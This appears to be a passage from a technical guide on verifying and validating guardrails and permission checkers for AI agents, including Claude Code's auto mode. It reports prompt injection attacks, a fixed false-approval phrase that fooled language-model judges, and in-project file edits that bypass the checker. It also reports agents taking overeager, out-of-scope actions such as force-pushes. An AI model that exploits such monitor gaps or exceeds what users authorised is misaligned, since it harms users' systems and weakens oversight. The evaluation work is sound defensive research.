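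In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until the function passes them. Next, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions, and the model revises the function again if Nagini finds an error. When the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, and the function determines whether the action may proceed.

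VeriGuard did well on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in ten scenarios. An average of 51.9 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded once VeriGuard was added. A simple guardrail that used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2 per cent of tasks with it, compared with 63.3 per cent with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof stage. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proofs stopped an attack, though they may still help with inputs that the benchmark lacks.

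On a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on websites, the full VeriGuard system with GPT-4o caught 99 per cent of violations, but about 9 per cent of its blocks were mistakes. A proof about the function cannot rule out such mistakes, because the model may pass the function the wrong arguments. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof is sound only if a user checks that the model's conditions express what the user meant.

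Their experiments show why a specification should cover the tool's response to a violation as well as its verdict. They kept the check the same and varied only the response. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised task completion to 62.1 per cent, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call and sending the same message stopped virtually all attacks, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of tasks.

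### AgentSpec

Many guardrails keep their rules in a separate language that is easier to read than program code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a predefined action, or having the model reconsider. The command checker's first rule would trigger before a shell command, check whether the command deletes a file outside the project, and stop the command if it does. The rule is short because the difficult part is in the Python function that performs the check, so developers need to verify that function too.

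Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, using 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the intended risk. In the remaining categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or about 91 per cent. On inspection, 58 of the 333 were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

The 91 per cent is probably too high for risks that the rule writers have not studied. They wrote the rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the experiment mainly shows that the language can express such rules. The experiment provides no evidence about deleting sensitive files, the category closest to the command checker's purpose, because the agent refused all 30 requests.

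In a simulated household, a robot using AgentSpec carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. Without AgentSpec, it carried out as many as 79 per cent of them in one category. AgentSpec also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. In simulated driving, hand-written rules kept the vehicle within the law in every scenario.

OpenAI's o1 model wrote less reliable rules. They caught 87.26 per cent of risky code and 70.96 per cent of household hazards, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The code and household tests were harder than those for the hand-written rules, because the researchers showed o1 a tenth of the cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

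### How many requirements rules can express

Rules can only help with requirements that someone can write as code. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is possible for the policies of three specialised agents. They call checks written this way symbolic guardrails, because ordinary code makes the decision instead of a language model.

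| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74 per cent) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most of these checks inspect the arguments of a tool call. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the airline's software can compare the ticket's owner with the customer making the request. The other five requirements needed a check on the order of events or on where information had travelled.

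The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups: tone and manner, not making things up, following a conversation in a set order, and common-sense judgment. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Developers could replace this with a rule that code can enforce, such as blocking compensation until the customer uses the word "compensation", but the agent would then be unable to compensate a customer who asks for "some money back".

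The 74 per cent figure is probably too high for a coding agent. The three agents in the study have fixed jobs and few tools, so their designers can list what they must not do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 61 per cent had no stated requirements and another 24 per cent had only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, which include coding agents, had verifiable rules that applied across tasks. The medical policy came from language models because its benchmark had no safety policy to study.

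The researchers also ran the agents with and without the checks. Without them, agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, even though their instructions contained the rules. With the checks there were no violations, but the experiment guaranteed this because the same code defined violations and blocked them. An error caused by a check misreading its requirement would not appear in the count. The completion rates are more informative. The in-car assistant finished 72 per cent of tasks with the checks and 59 per cent without. The other agents also finished more tasks, although some of these gains were small enough to be chance. The agents may have finished more because the error message after a block identified the broken rule, so they could try again.

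### What a runtime check can enforce

Even a well-written runtime check cannot enforce some requirements. A check that runs before each action can use only the agent's past actions and its proposed next one. It can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment and no later action can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety. "Never delete a file outside the project" is an example, because the violation happens when the file is deleted. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

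Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proved which rules a gate can enforce on AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible. The gate must never let a violation through and never interfere with an agent that is obeying the rule. It can enforce a rule if, and only if, the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise when the next action would break it.

No gate can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule, but the gate could not have detected this at any point because the confirmation could always have come later. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to send the confirmation. A gate can enforce a related rule, that the agent may not make a second payment until it has confirmed the first, which limits the damage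 to one unconfirmed payment.

A safety property can also be hard to check. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping running totals, but enforcing "never send personal information to an unapproved address" requires judging what counts as personal information. If a language model makes that judgment, Ray's guarantee holds only when the model classifies the information correctly.

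No algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and test for zero. Ray shows that such an algorithm does exist for a simpler language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and bans on sending anything after the user withdraws access. Designers therefore have a reason to keep rule languages simple.

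### Specifications for learned classifiers

A classifier that labels commands as harmful or harmless doesn't follow a short rule that a proof could use, so testers measure its two error rates and compare them with the limits in the specification. The specification also has to state which commands those limits apply to, as in "Of the shell commands that this agent proposes on staff laptops, the classifier misses at most 0.1 per cent of the harmful ones and blocks at most 2 per cent of the harmless ones." Testers should draw the test commands at random from the commands that the specification covers.

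With the same 5 per cent cut-off, the calculation behind the retailer's 299 commands also gives the highest miss rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with no misses in *n* independent trials:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 3,000 harmful commands, the miss rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level means that, if the true rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, at most about one such test in twenty would have no misses. A single miss in the 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent, so we could no longer say with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier in the example meets its specification.

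The trials have to be independent. Suppose a tester takes 30 commands and rewords each one 100 times. If the classifier gives the same verdict on all versions of a command, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent. Testers also lose the guarantee if they find a miss, retrain the classifier on it and run the same sample again. They need fresh commands after each retraining.

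Attackers choose inputs that the classifier is likely to misjudge, so its miss rate on ordinary commands does not predict its performance under attack. Ray tested 11 language-model judges by adding one short, fixed phrase, a false claim of prior approval, to the text they were assessing. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the judges.

Developers can adjust a classifier to meet a chosen limit on misses instead of testing it as it is. The classifier scores how dangerous each action looks and blocks actions that score above a threshold the developers set. Conformal calibration chooses this threshold from the scores of known harmful examples. It keeps the expected miss rate below the limit even if the classifier is poor, provided that future harmful actions resemble the examples.

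The guarantee can be useless in practice, because a tool can meet it by blocking everything. Ray calibrated 23 judges on a benchmark with 35 harmful instructions. With the miss rate limited to 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. The small sample is enough to explain this. The method cautiously adds one hypothetical miss to those it observes, and each half of the data had only 17 or 18 harmful examples, so even a judge that missed none was counted as missing more than 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, a judge based on the Gemma 2 9B model blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions, yet it would meet a specification that limits only the miss rate, because it missed only 1 per cent of harmful ones.

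### Coverage of the installed tool

Even a perfect check has no effect on actions that never reach it. The share of harmful actions that an installed tool stops is its coverage of those actions multiplied by the share that it catches:

share stopped = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

If a tool checks 60 per cent of harmful actions (its coverage) and misses 1 per cent of those (its miss rate), it stops 59.4 per cent of all harmful actions. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1 per cent raises that share to only 59.9 per cent, while increasing coverage to 90 per cent instead raises it to 89.1 per cent. A vendor that reports only the miss rate leaves out coverage, which matters more.

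Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measure coverage by comparing a control's own records with those of the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the part of the operating system that handles access to files, processes and the network, so it can record actions that the control never received. Their program replays the same 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run is identical. It then puts each action into one of three classes:

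- **Checked:** the action passed through the control.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without passing through it.
- **Prevented:** something outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stopped the action.

In tests of several real products in eight arrangements, every control left a substantial share of the test actions unchecked. In one arrangement that combined two controls, about half of the actions bypassed both. The second control added detail about actions the first already covered, but covered no new ones. A control inside the kernel checked fewer actions than its position would allow, because coverage depends on which kernel events the product monitors.

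These shares do not estimate coverage in ordinary work, because a real agent may take some of the 15 actions constantly and others rarely. The actions also used only 4 of the 15 kinds of route that Toyoda and colleagues identified, who drew their conclusions about the other 11 from analysis. They caution that "checked" "does not imply that the control makes a correct decision", so a tool can have full coverage and still wrongly allow everything.

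Two of their precautions would be easy to copy. Before each run, the program attempts one action that the control must block, and continues only if the control blocks it and the block appears in the records. A harness could test the command checker the same way at the start of every session by proposing to delete a scratch file outside the project. This would have exposed the earlier failure in which an update renamed the verdict field and every command ran. The program also searches the kernel records for signs of any action that the control reported as blocked, which would show that the block did not work.

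### Defaults and user settings

Whether a protection is running depends on the product and the user's settings. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 40 coding-agent harnesses for ten security mechanisms, such as path restrictions, command blocklists and audit logs. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83. They could not determine whether it was present in the other 112, and this was more common for closed-source products. Buyers of these products may be unable to tell from public material whether a protection exists.

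About half of the confirmed mechanisms were opt-in, meaning the user has to turn them on. The count of 205 includes more than protections, because one of the ten mechanisms is auto-approve, a mode that skips some or all confirmation prompts. For auto-approve, opt-in is the safer default. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, turning it on raised the share of successful attacks from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent.

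Users also turn protections off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives figures for the company's own coding agent:

- 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.
- 62 per cent of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules are very broad.

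Five per cent of users allow every shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts a general programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people avoid prompts, but the figures are direct counts of what users did. If a company's developers behave similarly, testing the permission checker with its default settings will not show how well many of their laptops are protected.

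Verification of an installed tool should record its settings as well as its version. Companies can also make some settings harder to weaken. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

### Errors that survive verification

A tool can pass every test, satisfy a formal proof and have full coverage, yet still allow serious harm, because these all depend on the specification, which may be incomplete. The original rules for the retailer's library, for example, did not mention databases.

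Developers can look for missing rules by starting from the harms they want to avoid and working backwards to the actions that could cause them. Hong and colleagues used an automated version of one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for their medical assistant. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements, far more than they could examine, and they kept 38 after sampling, merging and removing duplicates. Someone using the method therefore still has to decide which of thousands of candidates are worth enforcing.

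A rule can also change its meaning when someone translates it into formal language, and a proof based on the mistranslated rule shows only that the tool obeys the mistranslation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the original meaning. The review gave seven of its nine principal findings the lowest rating for certainty.

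Tests can repeat a misunderstanding too, particularly when one model writes both the program and its tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such tests are not independent evidence, because users must check whether the tests capture what they wanted. They support this with argument rather than measurement. Suppose a model takes "inside the project folder" to mean that a path begins with `/home/ana/app`. It writes the library that way, then writes a test that expects the library to allow deletions in `/home/ana/app-backup`. The test passes, even though that is a different folder. If the model also writes the same mistake into the conditions for a formal proof, the proof will succeed as well.

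A second person who works only from the three rules might avoid the mistake or repeat it. Running the commands on a disposable machine is more reliable, as long as one of the machine's folders has a name like `app-backup`. The test program can then detect that a folder outside the project is gone, regardless of how the model defined "inside".

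## Measuring detection accuracy at realistic rates of harm

Makers of learned classifiers usually report how well their tools sort actions already labelled harmful or harmless. The scores can change greatly with the labels, the choice of cases and the share of cases that are harmful, so a buyer needs to know all three before applying a score to her own agents.

### Miss rate, false-block rate, precision and F1

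Every verdict on a labelled action belongs in one of four cells.

| | Tool blocks | Tool allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Catch (*C*) | Miss (*M*) |
| **Harmless action** | False block (*F*) | Correct pass (*A*) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- miss rate = *M* / (*C* + *M*)
- false-block rate = *F* / (*F* + *A*)
- precision = *C* / (*C* + *F*), the share of blocks that are right
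- F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *F*)

F1 combines precision with the share of harmful actions caught, and is low if either is low. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

The miss rate depends only on the harmful actions in a test set and the false-block rate only on the harmless ones, so adding more harmless actions of the same sort changes neither rate, but it does change precision and F1. For example, a tool that misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones has a precision of 95 per cent and an F1 of 0.92 on a test set with 100 of each. With 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions, its precision falls to 15 per cent and its F1 to 0.26, even though its miss rate and false-block rate are the same.

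Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a tool detects no harm. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content, on a set of single agent actions called TS-Bench-Dojo. About 71 per cent of its verdicts were right, but its F1 was 0 because it caught none of the harmful actions. Most of the actions were harmless, so a tool that allowed everything would have had fairly high accuracy.

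### What agreement with labels can establish

Accuracy on a labelled set can help verify a classifier by showing that it meets the error limits in its specification. It can also help validate the classifier as evidence that the tool helps users, but only if the labels mark what would hurt those users, and the cases and the base rate match real use. The base rate is the share of actions that are harmful before the tool acts.

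Labels can also be consistently wrong. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) audits agents that label columns of brain-imaging data. Fixed rules produced the study's reference labels, so it describes agreement with them as "consistency, not correctness". The study also measured whether an agent chose the right action, such as accepting a label or referring it to a person. When one model received an earlier proposal to check, its agreement with the labels rose only from 86 to 87 per cent, but the share of cases in which it chose the right action rose from 41 to 83 per cent.

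The researchers' simplest control was a program that always repeated its first answer. It scored perfectly on the original cases and failed every pair in which the researchers had changed the decisive evidence. A guardrail can also score perfectly on a poor test set. If every `rm` command in the set is harmful and nothing else is, a tool can get every case right by blocking `rm`, without using any information about what the user asked for.

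### The same guardrail on different test sets

A classifier's accuracy can vary widely between test sets. Ray tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open classifier from Meta, on a hand-built set of 60 tool calls, where it missed 15 per cent of the violations and flagged 9 per cent of the harmless calls. He also tested it on cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. There it missed 46 per cent of the injections and flagged 10 per cent of the harmless tasks.

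The AgentDojo set had only 35 harmful cases, so the true figure behind the 54 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 70 per cent. Its cases were also bare instructions rather than full tool calls, which may account for some of the difference. But Zheng and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested the same classifier on single actions. Its F1 was 82.3 on TS-Bench-Harm and 26.1 on TS-Bench-Dojo. A likely reason is that content classifiers learn to recognise harmful subject matter, and an injected request to pay an invoice has the same subject matter as a legitimate one.

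The results also depend on how much of a session the tool evaluates. Zheng and colleagues compared guardrails on completed sessions and on single steps, where the tool must assess an action before it runs. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a guardrail called AgentDoG by training Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on agent safety. The newer guardrail, StepGuard, starts from the same model.

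| Average F1 | Completed sessions | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no safety training | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |

AgentDoG's training made it better at judging completed sessions but worse at judging single steps. The record of a completed session often includes the damage, whereas a guardrail that blocks actions has to judge them before the damage occurs. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on pairs of sessions that are identical up to the risky step and then diverge, which forces it to judge the step itself. They both built the tool and chose the tests, so someone else should repeat the comparison before a buyer relies on StepGuard's lead.

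The breakdown by type of error is more useful than the averages. AgentDoG caught 98.8 per cent of unsafe cases but blocked 73.5 per cent of safe ones. The untrained model blocked only 1.1 per cent of safe cases but missed 77.8 per cent of unsafe ones. AgentDoG has the higher F1 score, 58.6 to 35.8 out of 100, yet a coding agent would be unusable if nearly three in four of its harmless actions were blocked. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the untrained model would have the higher F1 score, though both scores would be below 1.

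### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated permission check, is a good case study because its maker published separate results for real and synthetic actions. It also has many users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a two-stage checker. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it decides. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action and stops instructions planted in files from reaching the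 checker.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent is the most relevant miss rate for ordinary users and also the least certain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. A 95 per cent confidence interval contains every true miss rate *p* for which 9 in 52 would not be a surprising result. Its ends are the two solutions of

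(9/52 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 52

which are about 9 and 30 per cent. For the synthetic attempts, the same calculation gives 4 to 7 per cent. The larger sample makes that estimate more precise, but it is a precise estimate of something else. Pooling the two sets would give a miss rate of about 6 per cent, which would mostly describe data leaks that Anthropic had generated for the test.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Anthropic measured the false-block rate on its own staff, whose habits may differ from those of its customers.

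In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

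### An independent stress test

A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside evaluation of auto mode, reported a miss rate of 81 per cent (interval 74 to 87), meaning the share of off-limits actions that auto mode allowed. The evaluation used 128 requests written for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files, many of them vague about scope. An answer key listed what the agent could touch in each case. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these affected something off limits. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20 per cent.

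The two intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference from 17 per cent. Part of the difference arises because auto mode does not check file edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. In the test, the agent often failed to find the command it expected and instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Such edits made up 51 of the 142 harmful actions. The checker therefore covered 64 per cent of harmful actions and caught 30 per cent of those, or 19 per cent of the total. It missed 70 per cent of the harmful actions it checked, compared with 81 per cent of all harmful actions, so the unchecked edits account for only 11 points of the difference.

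Most of the rest probably comes from the cases and the labels. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one task, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work, and someone had thought they were wrong.

Some of the labels also rely on rules that the user never stated. In the broadest requests, Ji and colleagues dropped the word "my", so the user asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs", but the answer key still permitted canceling only the user's own jobs. A checker that takes such a request literally is scored as having missed a violation. Anthropic's labels came partly from employees who refused the action themselves, and those refusals are better evidence of what a user wanted.

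Ji and colleagues correctly say that the two rates are not directly comparable. Their result is a warning for anyone who gives an agent vague instructions about shared systems, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's estimate for ordinary coding. The checker was also not much better at judging which actions to block when the stakes were higher. Its miss rate was 88 per cent on low-impact systems and 75 per cent on production systems, while its false-block rate was 9 per cent on low-impact systems and 35 per cent on production systems.

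### Testing whether permission changes the verdict

Whether an action is harmful often depends on who allowed it. For example, a refund is fine if a manager has delegated the decision, but not if she has withdrawn that delegation. Several studies in 2026 therefore held the action fixed and varied the permission.

For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), Jing, Chen and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in October. Each presents one operation in four contexts, and the evidence permits the operation in only two of them. A tool that always allows or always blocks therefore gets half right. On the 160 test cases, two of the eight guardrail set-ups made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, so its decisions barely depended on whether an operation was permitted.

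Jing and colleagues also checked why operations were blocked, which a miss rate does not show. One small model, which had to fill in a structured report with each verdict, let none of the 80 forbidden operations through. But 58 of them were blocked because the harness could not read the report, and the model completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced its output into a valid format, it completed 71 permitted operations and still let no forbidden ones through.

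Adding a second reviewer can also introduce many more errors than it removes. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the best single model wrongly approved one request. A second model with veto power removed that error but rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had approved.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks to test newer versions of three products. The checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of out-of-scope actions, respectively. Codex blocked 7 per cent of out-of-scope actions and 10 per cent of authorised ones. None of the products blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions at significantly different rates, in the statistical sense, so on these tasks a block gave almost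 no information about whether an action was out of scope.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool outputs. They added a sentence stating the scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions.

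| Checker | Misses: original request | Misses: scope stated | False blocks: original request | False blocks: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, which changing a blocking threshold cannot achieve. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated. The original-request figures differ from the earlier ones because the checkers' verdicts vary between runs. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 on three occasions.

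Using a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. An agent may cancel a job by sending only the job number, and a checker that receives no tool outputs cannot identify the job's owner. In one run, Codex gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium rating for risk but still approved 16 of them, usually citing their limited impact.

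The scope sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would write partial ones, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The maintenance tasks they used to test the sentences also had no attacker. It still seems sensible to state the scope in the request or in a standing policy. Anyone reporting a miss rate should also report how much of the permission was in the checker's input, since the same checker's miss rate can be 67 or 8 per cent depending on this.

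Who gave an instruction matters as well as what it permits. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice with identical wording, once as the user's request and once as text from an untrusted source, and counted how often a model rated the untrusted version as riskier. Chance would give 50 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the untrusted version as riskier 97 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50 per cent for one with half a billion.

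### Rare harm and false alarms

If harm is rare, most of the actions a checker blocks will be harmless, even if its error rates are low. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a checker with Anthropic's March error rates reviews them all. It blocks 83 of the harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of the roughly 4,083 blocked actions, about 2 per cent, are harmful.

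In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-block rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table keeps the error rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful actions per million | Catches | Misses | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
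| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more harmful actions would barely improve precision. With 100 harmful actions per million, the March checker would be right in only 2.4 per cent of its blocks even if it caught every harmful action. At its current detection rate, it would need a false-block rate of about 1 in 12,000 to be right in half of its blocks. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 36,000 harmless actions without a single false block.

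The rate of 100 harmful actions per million is an assumption, and a company would have trouble measuring its own rate because a random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about one harmful action. Precision is the easiest measure to get from real use, because someone can review the blocked actions. Misses are much harder to find. In the example, there are 17 among roughly 996,000 allowed actions, so a reviewer would have to read about 59,000 to find one. As a result, sets of real harmful actions tend to be small and consist of cases somebody happened to notice.

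A precision of 2 per cent can be acceptable if false blocks cause little disruption. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so Anthropic counts a false block as a single retry. There are about 48 false blocks for each harmful action caught. If each one delays the work by 30 seconds, they add 24 minutes of delay per catch. That delay is worthwhile if the catch prevents the loss of an afternoon's work, but not if it prevents a mistake that takes a minute to undo.

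The same arithmetic can justify a stricter setting. The fast filter alone would miss about 7 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 17, but it would make 85,000 false blocks. Each additional catch would add about 7,800 false blocks, or 65 hours at 30 seconds per block. A developer with backups should reject that tradeoff, but a company that could lose its only copy of its customer records might accept it. However, the estimated gain of ten catches comes from a difference of about five actions in Anthropic's sample of 52.

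Retries add little overhead only while false blocks are rare. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, three false blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance. On Yang and colleagues' maintenance tasks, Claude Code's checker initially blocked 37 per cent of authorised actions. If the errors were independent, any three consecutive authorised actions would then have about a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the stop.

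Low precision is a bigger problem when every block is sent to a person. Someone who gets 48 false alarms for each real one has good reason to stop reading them. The programmer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command among their permission prompts.

The 17 misses need a separate decision, because no number of retries makes up for them. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve each action by hand. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. The retailer with the live customer database needed a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. Even the lower end of the interval around Anthropic's figure, 9 per cent, is nine times that limit.

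## Checking that the test environment stands for real use

Most guardrail trials take place in an artificial setting, like the retailer's tests on a replica of its database. The agent runs in a simulated workplace, a second language model plays the user, and often a third grades the result.

Such a test environment is a simulation, so the engineers' standards apply to it literally. Verifying the environment means checking that it runs as designed. For example, it should restore deleted files before the next run, and the simulated user should follow its instructions. Validating it means comparing its results with those from real use. ASME notes that engineers often validate the parts of a complex system as well as the whole, and that the data used for validation should reflect the intended use. A model of city traffic, for instance, needs rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning.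 Similarly, a company that has compared its replica only with short, supervised sessions has little evidence that it represents overnight runs.

### The V&V 20 method

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, compares a simulated value *S* with a measured value *D* under the same conditions. The difference is the comparison error:

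*E* = *S* − *D*

Both values contain errors. If *T* is the true value, then *S* = *T* + δ_model + δ_num + δ_input, and *D* = *T* + δ_D. Subtracting one from the other removes *T*:

*E* = δ_model + (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D)

The engineer wants to know δ_model, the error that comes from wrong assumptions in the simulation. The National Academies in the United States call it model discrepancy, the gap that would remain even with the best inputs. Nobody knows the three errors in brackets, but engineers can estimate the typical size of each as a standard deviation, *u*. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

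*u*_val = √(*u*_num² + *u*_input² + *u*_D²)

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, δ_model lies within *E* ± 2*u*_val with about 95 per cent confidence.

| Uncertainty | Heated rod | Test environment for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical (*u*_num) | Too few segments | Too few simulated sessions |
| Input (*u*_input) | Imprecise figures for the metal's properties | Doubt about the right mix of tasks and simulated users |
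| Data (*u*_D) | Thermometer error | Too few real sessions |

The first row is the loosest match because a simulated office has no segments. But adding sessions still brings the average closer to the environment's long-run rate.

Suppose a company wants to know how often, with the library on, its agent makes a change the user did not want. The figures here are invented. The agent does so in 4.0 per cent of about 2,400 simulated sessions, and reviewers find the same problem in 2.5 per cent of about 975 real ones. The sample sizes give uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. Changing the task mix and the simulated user also moves the simulated rate by 0.6 points.

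*E* = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 points

*u*_val = √(0.4² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = √0.77 ≈ 0.88 points

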